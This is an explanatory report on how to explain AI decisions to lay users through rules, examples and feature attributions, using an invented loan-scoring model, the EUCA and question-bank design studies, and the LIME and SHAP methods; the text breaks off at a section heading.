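# Explaining AI systems to lay users with rules, examples and features

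## What rule, example and feature explanations are

Rule, example and feature explanations are three ways to tell someone without technical training why an AI system gave a particular answer. A rule explanation is an if-then statement about the system's behaviour. An example explanation shows the person another case to compare with their own. A feature explanation lists the pieces of information that most affected the answer and whether each counted for or against it.

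All three come from explainable AI, a research field that has mostly served engineers debugging their own models. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) searched the technical literature for kinds of explanation that people can follow with no knowledge of machine learning. Their design framework, *EUCA*, includes the eight they kept, all built on features, examples or rules, and four kinds of background information, such as how well the system performs. It is intended for lay users, who use an AI system or are affected by its decisions but have no training in machine learning. A loan officer with a finance degree is a lay user in this sense, and so is the person applying for the loan.

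### Why people cannot see how a model decides

A predictive model is a procedure that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a guess about something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay. Usually a learning algorithm builds the model from past cases, adjusting numbers inside it until the guesses fit what happened, rather than a programmer writing out the procedure.

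Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, gives three reasons why AI systems are opaque: companies and states keep them secret, most people lack the training to read them, and some models are opaque by their nature and scale, even to experts with full access. Neural networks are the standard example of the third. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications (Molnar, 2025, *Methods Overview*), and no human can follow them from input to output.

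European law now requires more than an end to secrecy. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the resulting ruling, which requires whoever is responsible for such a decision to describe the procedure so that the customer can understand which personal data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. Publishing it would end the secrecy but would not remove Burrell's other two obstacles.

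### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Take an invented lender that scores each applicant with one line of arithmetic:

score = 0.1 × (income − 40) − 0.2 × (debt share − 30) + 0.5 × (years in job − 4)

Income is in thousands a year, and debt share is the percentage of income that goes on existing debts. The lender approves applicants who score zero or above. The numbers 40, 30 and 4 are the average applicant's values, so that applicant scores 0 and just qualifies. Ana scores below zero, so she doesn't get the loan.

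| Feature | Average applicant | Ana | Effect on Ana's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 46 | +0.6 |
| Debt share (per cent) | 30 | 40 | −2.0 |
| Years in job | 4 | 5 | +0.5 |
| **Score** | **0** | **−0.9** | |

This model is transparent. It consists entirely of the formula, so anyone who has the formula and can do the arithmetic can work out what the lender will decide. Few real models are so simple. Molnar would reserve the phrase "entirely interpretable" for very short formulas and very small decision trees, if he used it at all.

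A complex model can be explained with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it and that people can read. ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes the usual method, which is to build a decision tree or a list of rules from the data and the complex model's predictions. Suppose Ana's lender wanted a surrogate even simpler than its own formula, and chose the rule "refuse anyone whose debt share is above 35 per cent". The rule correctly predicts that Ana is refused. But it also predicts a refusal for an applicant who has the same debt share and the same five years in the job but an income of 60 thousand, and that applicant scores 0.5 and gets the loan.

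An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model does (some papers write *fidelity* or *correctness*). A surrogate usually gives up some faithfulness to be simple. The common methods for scoring features can have the same problem. Molnar observes that they are themselves a kind of model laid on top of the one they explain, and doubts that they suit high-stakes justification.

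Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, such as Ana's refusal, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across all applicants. The formula is global. The last column of the table is local, and it misleads anyone who treats it as global. Ana's income added 0.6 and her time in the job added 0.5, so income seems to matter slightly more. But one extra year in the job adds as much as an extra 5 thousand in income, and ten years in the job would add 3.0. *Incremental XAI* (2024) notes that designers often supply only local explanations, which people may misuse for general understanding.

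### Ana's refusal in each form

A feature explanation for Ana could run: *Your debt share counted heavily against you, while your income and your time in the job counted a little in your favour.* This leaves out the pass mark, so she cannot tell whether she missed by a hair or by a mile. It leaves out the yardstick too. Her income counts in her favour only because it is above the average applicant's. Against a comparison group of people earning 50 thousand, the same income would count against her. (Where the underlying model is too complex for arithmetic of this kind, software estimates the effects by feeding it altered cases.)

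An example explanation could read: *An applicant with an income of 45 thousand, a debt share of 39 per cent and five years in the job was also refused.* That applicant scores −0.8. Ana learns that the lender treated someone like her in the same way, but not which of the three figures led to the refusal. Jin and colleagues note the same drawback and suggest that designers let users compare cases side by side, feature by feature.

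The case in that sentence is a similar example, one whose features are close to Ana's. A typical example, or prototype, represents the group the model puts her in and doesn't have to resemble her. For example, an applicant in the first year of a job, earning 25 thousand, with a debt share of 55 per cent, is a very typical refusal. A counterfactual is Ana's own case, changed just enough to get the other answer. With a debt share of 35.5 per cent instead of 40, she would score 0 and get her loan.

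A rule explanation could run: *If income is at most 50 thousand, debt share is at least 38 per cent and time in the job is at most five years, the model refuses.* This rule is completely faithful, since even the best-placed applicant it covers scores −0.1. But it gives no information about applicants it does not cover. Ana might reasonably reduce her debt share to 37 per cent, which would take her outside the rule, and the model would still refuse her, with a score of −0.3. Jin and colleagues class rules as global explanations, and a set of rules that covered every applicant would be one. A single rule drawn around one person's case is better described as local, which is how Molnar classifies such rules.

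All three sentences are true, but people read too much into even true explanations, and the clearest ones may mislead them most. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people explanations of simple, transparent models, so the explanations could not be unfaithful. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and one that it gave no information about. Feature importance was one of the two kinds of explanation that participants understood best and one of the two that misled them most. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but less misleading. Participants who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who saw its limits.

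*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants generally read correctly whatever an explanation stated. When asked for something it did not contain, they often made up an answer from guesses about how the explanation worked, without noticing that they had done so. More explanations, whether on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct this. In an online study with 316 people, a chatbot did help when it first told users why the current explanation could not answer their question and then supplied one that could. Ana's lender could apply this fairly easily by adding a note to the similar case that it does not show which figure mattered most.

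### What teachers mean by a scaffold

In education research, *scaffolding* is help that lets people do what they cannot yet do alone. David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term in 1976, in a study of adults helping small children build a pyramid out of wooden blocks. Pea (2004), in *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts*, quotes their definition of it as a process that enables a novice to achieve a goal "beyond his unassisted efforts". The adult watches how the child is doing, gives as much help as the child needs, and gives less as the child improves.

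Van de Pol, Volman and Beishuizen (2010), in *Scaffolding in teacher-student interaction*, reviewed a decade of research and found three features that characterize scaffolding. The help depends on the learner's current state (contingency), it decreases over time (fading), and the learner eventually takes charge of the task (transfer of responsibility). Pea considers fading essential. Permanent support may be valuable, but he regards the result as a joint achievement of person and tool. A pocket calculator is an example of permanent support, since it gives correct square roots without teaching the user how to find them.

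Writers on explainable AI use the word "scaffolding" more loosely. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) describes it as adjusting the help to what the other person currently understands, which is contingency without the fading. If an explanation is a scaffold in the stricter sense, designers have to judge it by what users can do once it is removed. With her feature explanation in front of her, Ana can say that her debt share was the problem, but she is only reading it back. Suppose the explanation is taken away and she is asked about a new applicant with an income of 43 thousand, a debt share of 40 per cent and nine years in the job. Anyone who concluded from the explanation that "a debt share of 40 means no" will predict a refusal, but the model approves the applicant, at 0.8. Researchers have several standard tests built on questions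 like this.

Not every explanation has to pass. A loan officer who sees the explanation on screen for every application may need only the calculator. But Ana sees it only once, and anything she does about her debts will come months later.

### Clear, understood, trusted, usable

People who say that an explanation "works" may mean that the user finds it clear, understands the model (can predict what it will do), or trusts the model (is willing to accept its decisions). They may also mean that the user can act, for example by paying down a debt, correcting a mistake in their file, or contesting a refusal.

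How well people think they understand an AI system often differs from how well they do understand it, and asking them is much easier than testing them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tried explanations on people. Explanations tended to raise participants' ratings of their own understanding, but the results were mixed when studies tested that understanding.

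In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of the kind engineers use to explain models, with and without a plain-language commentary from a language model. The commentary raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales, and people with the least experience of such charts gained most. These results are self-reported, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no objective measure of what participants understood. The larger gain among newcomers could mean that the commentary reached the people who needed it or, equally, that newcomers are easiest to reassure.

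Trust also needs separate handling because more of it is not always better. If the loan model is wrong about Ana, an explanation that leaves her content with the refusal harms her. A good explanation may well reduce trust. If Ana learns that the formula does not include the reason for her debts, such as a period of illness, her better understanding gives her grounds to trust it less. Here too, Rong and colleagues found mixed results, with explanations raising trust in some studies but not in others.

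How well an explanation helps someone act can be independent of its other qualities. If Ana is told to get her debt share to 35.5 per cent, she can follow the instruction without knowing how the model treats income or years in the job. She can also understand the formula completely but have no money to pay off her debt. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) object that claims of "actionable" explanations have rested on researchers' intuition, and offer a seven-question instrument for measuring actionability. In two user studies, the instrument distinguished between kinds of explanation in ways that matched human judgement, though the scores varied with context.

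It is not obvious what counts as acting on an explanation. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) lists 60 things users may need to do in response to an AI system, and matches them to 12 kinds of information. Of the 60, 17 are steps in the outside world, as Ana's repayments would be, 13 are interactions with the AI system, and 30 are changes in the user's own state of mind. Under that broad definition, understanding a model would count as acting on an explanation, so the fourth outcome would include the second. A narrower definition that excludes changes of mind is more useful for someone in Ana's position, since those alone will not get her the loan.

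## Finding out what users need explained

When Ana asks "Why did you turn me down?", she may suspect that the lender has the wrong salary on file, or she may accept the figures and want to know how to get the loan next year. If the lender tells her that her debt share counted heavily against her, that answers her literal question but doesn't settle either concern. Designers therefore first need to find out what people in her position want to know.

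### How people explain things to each other

Miller complained in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that most work on explainable AI relied on researchers' intuition about what makes a good explanation. He reviewed what philosophy, psychology and cognitive science had found about how people explain things. As Jin and colleagues summarize it, people like simple, causal explanations, pick out a few causes instead of listing them all, and adjust what they say to the listener. Their explanations are also contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else.

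The contrast can change the answer. Suppose Ana has a colleague with the same income and the same five years in the job, who got the loan with a debt share of 34 per cent. Next to this colleague, who scores 0.3, Ana lost out because of her debts. But she may be thinking of her sister, who has the same debt share as Ana and the same time in the job, and who got the loan on an income of 60 thousand. Next to her sister, Ana lost out because of her income, which the feature explanation counted in her favour. Both answers are correct, and software can't choose between them without knowing whom Ana has in mind. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, point out that the model often has no access to the outcome the user is comparing with. (This Miller is Sarah; the author of the review is Tim.)

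### From users' questions to a question bank

Brian Lim and Anind Dey started collecting users' questions in 2009. They gave an online crowd scenarios about context-aware applications (software that reacts to things like the user's location) and sorted the questions that people asked. People asked why the system had produced a particular result and why it hadn't produced a different one. They also asked how it worked in general, what it would do if the situation were different, what information it had used and how certain it was. A later version of the list added "how to" questions, about what it would take to get a particular result. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 user studies, lists nearly the same questions among the goals researchers use to classify explanations.

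In 2019 Danding Wang, Lim and two colleagues published a framework based on theories of human reasoning. They argued that explanations should support the way people reason and counter their biases. For example, a loan officer who has already decided to refuse Ana might need to see the two figures that counted in her favour. A follow-up paper linked the question types to three goals: narrowing down causes, learning something general, and predicting or controlling what happens. Jin and colleagues find the framework too abstract to guide the design of a particular product, and object that no user study supports the links in the follow-up.

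Liao and colleagues started by listing the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce. They grouped these by what the user would see and worked out which questions each kind could answer. The resulting "question bank" has nine categories. Three ask what data the model learned from, what its output means and how well it performs. The other six are *how* (the overall logic), *why*, *why not*, *what if*, *how to be that* (the smallest change that would produce a different prediction) and *how to still be this* (the largest change that would leave the prediction as it is). Ana has little use for the last, but it might be useful to her colleague, whose debt share could rise from 34 to 35.5 per cent and who would still get the loan.

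They then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different products. Each listed the questions that users of their product asked before seeing the question bank, which was laid out on cards. The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Of the other 46, 22 applied to only one product. The rest included questions about how the system changes over time, how other people have fared with it and what a term means. The bank was bound to miss questions like these because it was built from available explanation algorithms, none of which defines a term such as "debt share".

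*Why* questions came up for every product and often ranked at the top. A designer of supply-chain software explained that users want to know why a delivery will be late because the reason determines what they do next. They can do nothing about the weather, but a quick phone call may fix a small problem.

*What if* and *how to be* questions, by contrast, ranked low, and the designers recalled only three of them. This is surprising, since Ana would surely want to know how to get the loan. It is probably because most of these products supported professionals, such as doctors and supply-chain managers, who make decisions about other people and things. Liao and colleagues add that few commercial products had features for answering these questions, and people may not ask for what they have never seen.

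They also found that needs varied with the user's reason for asking, the moment (such as first use or a surprising result), the type of data, the stakes and time pressure of the decision, and the user's knowledge and role. They suggest considering these factors but do not claim to predict what a given user will ask. The limitations they list are fairly serious for this report: they collected all the questions through designers, every designer worked for the same company, and the products were mainly for high-stakes tasks.

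### EUCA's twelve forms

To develop their framework, EUCA, Jin and colleagues showed lay users explanations that looked finished. Users and designers generally don't know what explanation software can produce, so a team that only asks people what they want may end up with a design that nobody can build. EUCA tries to avoid this by offering users only forms of explanation for which algorithms already exist.

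The researchers kept searching the literature until no new forms turned up. Besides being easy to follow, each form had to carry different information from the others. They made one exception, because a decision tree contains much the same information as a set of rules. They included both, since different algorithms usually generate them and they look different to users. The twelve forms are:

- **Features.** *Feature attribution* scores each feature's contribution, as in Ana's −2.0 for debt share. *Feature shape* is a chart of how the prediction changes as one feature changes. For Ana's debt share it would be a straight line, falling by 0.2 with every percentage point. *Feature interaction* charts the joint effect of two features. Ana's lender has no interactions to show, because its formula simply adds the effects together.
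- **Examples.** These are the *similar*, *typical* and *counterfactual* examples.
- **Rules.** These are *decision rules* and the *decision tree*, which draws such rules as branching paths.
- **Background.** *Input* is the information the model received about the case. *Output* is the prediction, with its certainty. *Performance* is how often or how far the model is wrong, and *dataset* describes the cases it learned from.

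A team using EUCA first picks a few features that users will recognise and writes them into templates, with each card showing one form of explanation. The contents can be made up at this stage, and the team may prepare several versions of a card, such as a chart and a sentence. Users then choose, rank, combine and alter the cards, or sketch new ones, and explain their choices. The designers use these sessions to make a rough mock-up, which they take back to users and revise. Developers look up an algorithm for each chosen form and build a working version only after the design has settled. Because cards take little effort to make, the team can drop a bad idea before working on it for months.

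### What 32 people did with the cards

Jin and colleagues tried this in 2019 with 32 adults from Greater Vancouver, aged 19 to 73, none of whom had training in AI, machine learning or data science. The four imaginary tasks were pricing a house for sale, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and using a bird-recognition tool to study for a biology exam.

Storyboards in the tasks presented eleven explanation goals, or reasons for wanting an explanation. Four involved checking the AI: deciding how far to trust it, making sure it was safe, looking for bias, and working out what to do when it disagreed with the user. In six, the user wanted to get something from the AI: a better outcome, new knowledge, a way to tell similar things apart, material for a conversation, material for a report, or help weighing competing aims. The last arose when the AI confirmed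 what the user already thought. Each task included only some of the goals; safety, for example, came up only in the car task.

Before seeing any cards, participants said whether they would want an explanation and what it should contain. A researcher then took them through the cards, and for each goal the participants picked and ranked the most useful ones. They included feature attribution in 143 of 248 selections (58 per cent). Their comments on the eight main forms, and the goals each form suited, were roughly as follows.

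| Form | In its favour | Against it | Goals it suited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Clear at a glance; shows what the AI weighed | People read it as cause and effect | Checking a prediction |
| Feature shape | Shows what changing one feature would do | Ignores the other features; many charts overwhelm | Improving an outcome; finding bias |
| Feature interaction | Shows two features working together | Only a few people could read the chart | Improving an outcome |
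| Similar example | Comparing cases comes naturally | Confusing when the cases have different predictions | Checking a prediction |
| Typical example | Keeps categories distinct | Most people missed the idea | Checking a prediction; finding bias |
| Counterfactual example | The most direct advice on what to change | Hard to grasp; can blur lookalikes | Improving an outcome; telling similar things apart |
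| Decision rule | Reads like a human explanation | Vague if short, hard to follow if long | Learning; reports; talking to others |
| Decision tree | Lays out the process and the alternatives | Confusing even with two features and two levels | Telling similar things apart; comparing outcomes |

The same form of explanation could succeed in one task and fail in another. Counterfactual examples helped people see what might raise the price of a house. With birds, one participant valued the highlighted difference between two species but worried about remembering the wrong thing after seeing two such similar birds together. Rules were more precise, since a colour is more exact in writing than in a photograph, but people also wanted to see the bird.

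When the AI agreed with them, some participants saw no reason to read an explanation. When it disagreed, most wanted one, and many asked for a list of the key features so that they could compare the AI's reasoning with their own. A few who were sure of their own judgement would have stopped trusting the AI without reading an explanation. This matters for Ana's lender because applicants don't expect a refusal.

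The Vancouver findings on background information clearly differed from those of the IBM interviews. The designers interviewed had repeatedly put performance at the bottom, especially for users who knew little about AI, partly because they thought lay people would struggle with the numbers. But most of the Vancouver participants said they would need to know an AI's accuracy before trusting it. Several admitted that they couldn't judge a medical model's reasoning and could rely only on its record. The designers were partly right about the numbers. Almost everyone understood how often a bird recogniser was wrong, but many didn't understand an error given as a margin around a house price. Some participants also suggested showing performance once, before people start using the system, rather than with every prediction. That would partly reconcile the two studies, since most of the designers' users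 had presumably already started using their systems.

Participants disagreed on whether the output should be a single figure or a range. One liked a house price range of $638,000 to $662,000 because it gave a seller room to bargain, while others took a wide range as a sign that the AI didn't know. Of the background items, the description of the training data was the hardest to understand. Some participants mistook its chart for a feature shape even after the researchers had explained it.

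### Three ways of misreading a card

People who wanted to improve an outcome tended to assume that the features important to its prediction caused it. One participant saw that body weight mattered more than exercise to the predicted diabetes risk, and concluded that changing their diet would be better than going to the gym every day. But a model can use weight to predict diabetes without weight being the cause, so lowering the prediction might not lower the risk. Jin and colleagues recommend warning users about this.

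Ana's case is slightly different because the lender acts on the score, so anything that raises the score will help her get the loan, whether or not it makes her more likely to repay. But she could still be wrong to assume that she should work on the feature with the biggest figure. Her debt share lowered her score by 2.0 points, while her time in the job raised it by 0.5, but if nothing else changes, she will reach the pass mark just by staying in her job for another 1.8 years.

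Most participants also mistook typical examples for similar ones, and so missed what typical examples are useful for. One participant who understood the difference said that if the typical case were a man with quite different characteristics from hers, she would wonder whether the model worked for people like her. The card can needlessly alarm users who confuse the two. If Ana thinks the lender's typical refusal, a low earner in the first year of a job, is meant to be similar to her, she will conclude that the lender has mixed up her file.

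Some participants misread rules as instructions that people had given to the AI. One said of the self-driving car's rule that "it is giving very clear instructions to the AI". Such a rule usually describes what a model has already learned from data. Someone who makes this mistake with a learned credit model may want to complain to the person who wrote the rule, although no person wrote it.

### How much the study can support

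The content on the cards was invented and did not come from a working model. Participants said their chosen combination of cards met the goal in 231 of 279 responses (83 per cent), but they never had to rely on it for a real decision. A few picked a card for the particular features printed on it rather than for its form. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of the form from that of its contents, its visual design or the task, and advise against using the counts to choose a form without testing it with users.

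The study recorded what people preferred and said, but did not measure whether they understood. The researcher had also answered everyone's questions about the cards before the sorting began. The study found that all participants grasped feature attribution intuitively, but they had an expert sitting next to them, which Ana will not have. Their preference for it may also be a poor guide, given how badly feature importance misled people in the experiment by Xuan, Small and colleagues. The misreadings are better evidence than the preferences, since people made these mistakes even with help. The study can't show how common the misreadings are among lay users generally, because its participants were 32 volunteers who answered posters and online notices in one Canadian region. Only six of them used AI at work or in daily life, which would be unusual in a sample now.

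### Should a question lead straight to a form?

Liao and colleagues suggest that a designer identify the user's main question, look up the methods that can answer it, and choose among them with a data scientist. Jin and colleagues object that users don't see anything until the team has already designed or built a solution and is reluctant to give it up. A fixed list of questions may also leave out what a particular user needs. Nobody had tested whether the methods paired with each question answer it for users.

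The last objection is the strongest, but it also applies to EUCA, which recommends forms of explanation for particular goals without having measured whether they achieve them. Jin and colleagues also seem unfair in classing the question bank with frameworks that start from users' wishes and neglect what is technically possible, since Liao and colleagues deliberately built it from existing algorithms. Liao and colleagues also proposed having users sort the question cards, so both groups want users involved early, but they differ over whether users should choose questions or explanations.

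There is a good case for first asking users what they want to know and then showing them explanations on cards. Given only a set of explanations to choose from, Ana might well pick the feature attribution because it is the easiest to read, even if she wants to know how to get the loan. Asking for her question first would catch that. Showing her a card will then reveal that she mistakes the typical refusal for a description of herself, which her question alone won't show.

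Each tool's creators have since used it in further work. In *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a full design process, in which users' questions guide the choice of technique, the design and the evaluation. They demonstrated it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. Jin and colleagues interviewed 25 doctors and used EUCA to design prototypes with them for work with medical images. These projects suggest that the tools are practical for specialists as well as lay users, but worked cases can't show whether a team would have designed something worse without the tool.

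### Ana's questions and the forms that might answer them

Ma (2024) observes in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of user studies, that researchers often confuse contrastive explanations, which answer "why not?", with counterfactual ones, which mainly answer "how could I get the other result?". For example, comparing Ana with her colleague explains why Ana didn't get the loan. It doesn't tell her the least she would have to change to get it, because the colleague scored higher than necessary to pass.

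The pairings below draw on the question bank and EUCA. The lender could use them as a shortlist, put each on a card and try them with a few applicants.

| Ana's question | Type | Candidate form | What she would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you have my details right? | Input | Input | Income 46 thousand, debt share 40 per cent, five years in the job |
| Why did you turn me down? | Why | Feature attribution | Debt share −2.0, income +0.6, years in job +0.5 |
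| Do you treat similar people the same way? | Why | Similar example | The lender also refused someone with 45 thousand, 39 per cent and five years |
| Why did my colleague get the loan and not me? | Why not | Counterfactual example, with the difference highlighted | The colleague's debt share is 34 per cent; the other figures are the same |
| What would get me the loan? | How to be that | Counterfactual example | A debt share of 35.5 per cent, or an income of 55 thousand, or 6.8 years in the job |
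| What if I earned 50 thousand? | What if | Feature shape | Her score would rise to −0.5, still a refusal |
| How do you decide in general? | How | Decision rules or a tree; here the formula is short enough to show | How all three figures combine, and that zero is the pass mark |
| How often are you wrong? | Performance | Performance | How many approved borrowers failed to repay; the lender can't know how many refused applicants would have repaid |
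| What is a "debt share"? | Terminology | None of the twelve; a plain definition | The percentage of her income that goes on existing debts |

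## Explaining with the features that counted

The Vancouver participants chose the feature attribution card most often. Ana's lender uses a one-line formula, so it can work out the attribution scores by hand. A bank that uses a neural network needs software to estimate them. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, do this in different ways.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which can explain any classifier without access to its inner workings. It builds a surrogate, but one that only has to imitate the original model in the neighbourhood of a single case. The steps are:

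1. Divide the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph.
2. Make thousands of variations by removing some of the parts at random (deleting words, or greying out patches).
3. Record the model's prediction for each variation.
4. Give each variation a weight, which is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a short weighted sum to the predictions. Its coefficients are the explanation.

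Put formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the variations z, and f(z) is the original model's prediction for each. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variation's distance from the original case and σ sets how far "nearby" extends. The last term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it only to rule out explanations with more than a fixed number of features, because people can't take in hundreds.

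In one of their examples, a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" correctly classified 94 per cent of posts that were not in its training data. LIME showed that it was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. People don't need to know any machine learning to see from this explanation that the classifier would fail elsewhere.

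Ribeiro and colleagues also point out two limits. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because it is sepia-toned, no patch of the photograph can explain the prediction. And if the model's behaviour changes sharply even for inputs close to the case, no weighted sum will be faithful to it.

### SHAP: averaging over every order

SHAP uses a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among members whose contributions depend on one another. Several methods had already applied his solution to predictions when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought these methods and LIME into one framework.

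The calculation starts from the average applicant, who scores 0. It replaces the average figures, one at a time, with Ana's and credits each change in the score to the feature just replaced. The credit may depend on which features were replaced earlier, so the calculation repeats this for every possible order, six for three features, and averages the results. With the lender's formula the order makes no difference, and the averages are +0.6 for income, −2.0 for debt share and +0.5 for years in the job, which add up to Ana's score of −0.9.

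The general formula for the credit due to feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. In Ana's case, v(S) is the score of an applicant who has Ana's figures for the features in S and average figures for the rest. The second bracket is the change in score from adding feature i to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

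Lundberg and Lee showed that only this way of dividing the credit meets three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when the model changes to give it a larger effect. LIME does not guarantee the first or the last.

This method takes a lot of computing time because the number of groups doubles with every feature, so a model with 20 features has over a million. Software usually tries a sample of the orders or uses a shortcut for a particular kind of model. For a formula like the lender's, the shortcut is to multiply each feature's weight by its distance from the average. This shortcut produced the last column of Ana's table.

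### An extra rule that the bars can't show

Suppose the lender deducts one extra point from anyone with both an income above 45 thousand and a debt share above 35 per cent. Ana meets both conditions, so her score falls to −1.9. The order of replacement now matters, because the deduction is attributed to whichever of the two features is replaced second.

| Feature | Credit if it comes before the other | Credit if it comes after the other | Average |
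|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Debt share | −2.0 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
| Years in job (any order) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

SHAP splits the deduction equally, and the scores still add up correctly. But Ana could not work out the new rule from a bar chart of +0.1, −2.5 and +0.5. Her income looks irrelevant, yet if she earned 45 thousand instead of 46 thousand, she would avoid the deduction and score −1.0. Under the old formula, she needed a debt share of 35.5 per cent to get the loan. That share would now leave her at −1.0, while 35 per cent would raise her score to 0.1 and get her the loan.

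Listing the effect of every combination of features would reveal the rule, but there are so many combinations that the list would be long. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, propose a compromise in which features that interact strongly share a bar. Ana would see −2.4 for income and debt share together and +0.5 for her years in the job. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, such explanations were more accurate than SHAP's and easier to interpret than the full list. Ana could tell from the shared bar that her income and debt share interact, but not how. The lender could explain that better by writing the rule out in a sentence.

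### Heatmaps, curves and grids

For images and text, designers usually shade the pixels or words that counted most, producing a saliency map, or heatmap. LIME and SHAP can supply the scores for the shading, and so can gradient methods, which measure how much the prediction would change if one pixel changed slightly. A heatmap shows which part of the input was important, but not what was important about it. If a bird recogniser's heatmap highlights the wing, a biology student still can't tell whether the colour, the shape or the stripes mattered most.

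The lender's extra rule shows up in a feature-shape plot. Ana's otherwise straight line for debt share drops by a full point just above 35 per cent, while the line for an applicant who earns 40 thousand has no drop. Many plots show an average over all applicants. If half of them earned more than 45 thousand, the average curve would drop by half a point, although no individual applicant's curve does. Ana's lender should therefore show her the curve for her own case.

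People can misread even a personal curve as showing how important a feature is, as Xuan and colleagues found in their interviews for *Explanation Navigator*. Ana's curve for years in the job rises steeply, by half a point a year, but that feature has added only 0.5 to her score because she is just one year above average.

Designers can show an interaction directly by plotting two features along the sides of a grid and colouring each square by the prediction. Ana would see a dark corner where high income meets high debt. Few of the Vancouver participants could read such a chart, and experts may not do much better. The people who tried out *FINCH* (2025), a tool for displaying interactions, all had a lot of experience in machine learning. They all struggled with its interaction display, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

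### How correct does a heatmap have to be?

Developers work hard to make attributions more faithful, assuming that people will then understand the model better. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 200 people. Participants saw a wiggly curve and had to predict whether an AI would put it in class A or class B, a task known as forward simulation. Class A curves had an extra peak somewhere along their length, and class B curves had an extra valley. Random wiggles of about the same size made the extra peak or valley hard to spot, so participants needed a heatmap, which showed where it was but not which of the two it was.

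In place of a real AI, the researchers used a rule they had written themselves, so they knew exactly where a correct heatmap should be and could make it wrong by a chosen amount by sliding it sideways. Each participant saw heatmaps that overlapped the right region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and were then tested on 20 more without it. Guessing would get 50 per cent right.

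| Heatmap correctness | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 69.0 per cent | 14 of 51 |
| 85 per cent | 62.5 per cent | 17 of 51 |
| 70 per cent | 54.4 per cent | 4 of 50 |
| 55 per cent | 52.5 per cent | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 per cent correctness than at 85 or 100. It fell no further at 55 per cent, presumably because people at 70 per cent were already close to guessing. The researchers could rule out an additional drop of ten percentage points or more. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. The true difference could be anywhere from zero to 15 points, so developers cannot conclude from this study that 85 per cent is good enough.

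With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others did little better than chance. With heatmaps that were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps lowered the average score by reducing the number of people who worked out how to do the task, rather than by making everyone slightly worse at it.

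Predicting well also did not always mean knowing the rule. Of those 23 successful participants, 12 described the right pattern, 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the AI's rule, or may have found a shape hard to put into words. Across the whole study, another 23 people wrote only about the coloured regions, not the curve underneath. They may have had difficulty with the heatmap itself.

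Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how accurate their predictions were. When the heatmaps were 55 per cent correct, 37 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent when the heatmaps were fully correct. The ratings were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then mainly among people who were predicting well anyway.

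These percentages don't apply directly to LIME or SHAP. They measure overlap with a known correct region, which real models don't provide, and the errors of real methods are less regular than a sideways shift. Every group also had a heatmap, so the study can't show whether a 70 per cent heatmap is useless or worse than none. It does show that many people still have to guess even when the heatmap is perfect.

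### Bars with and without a direction

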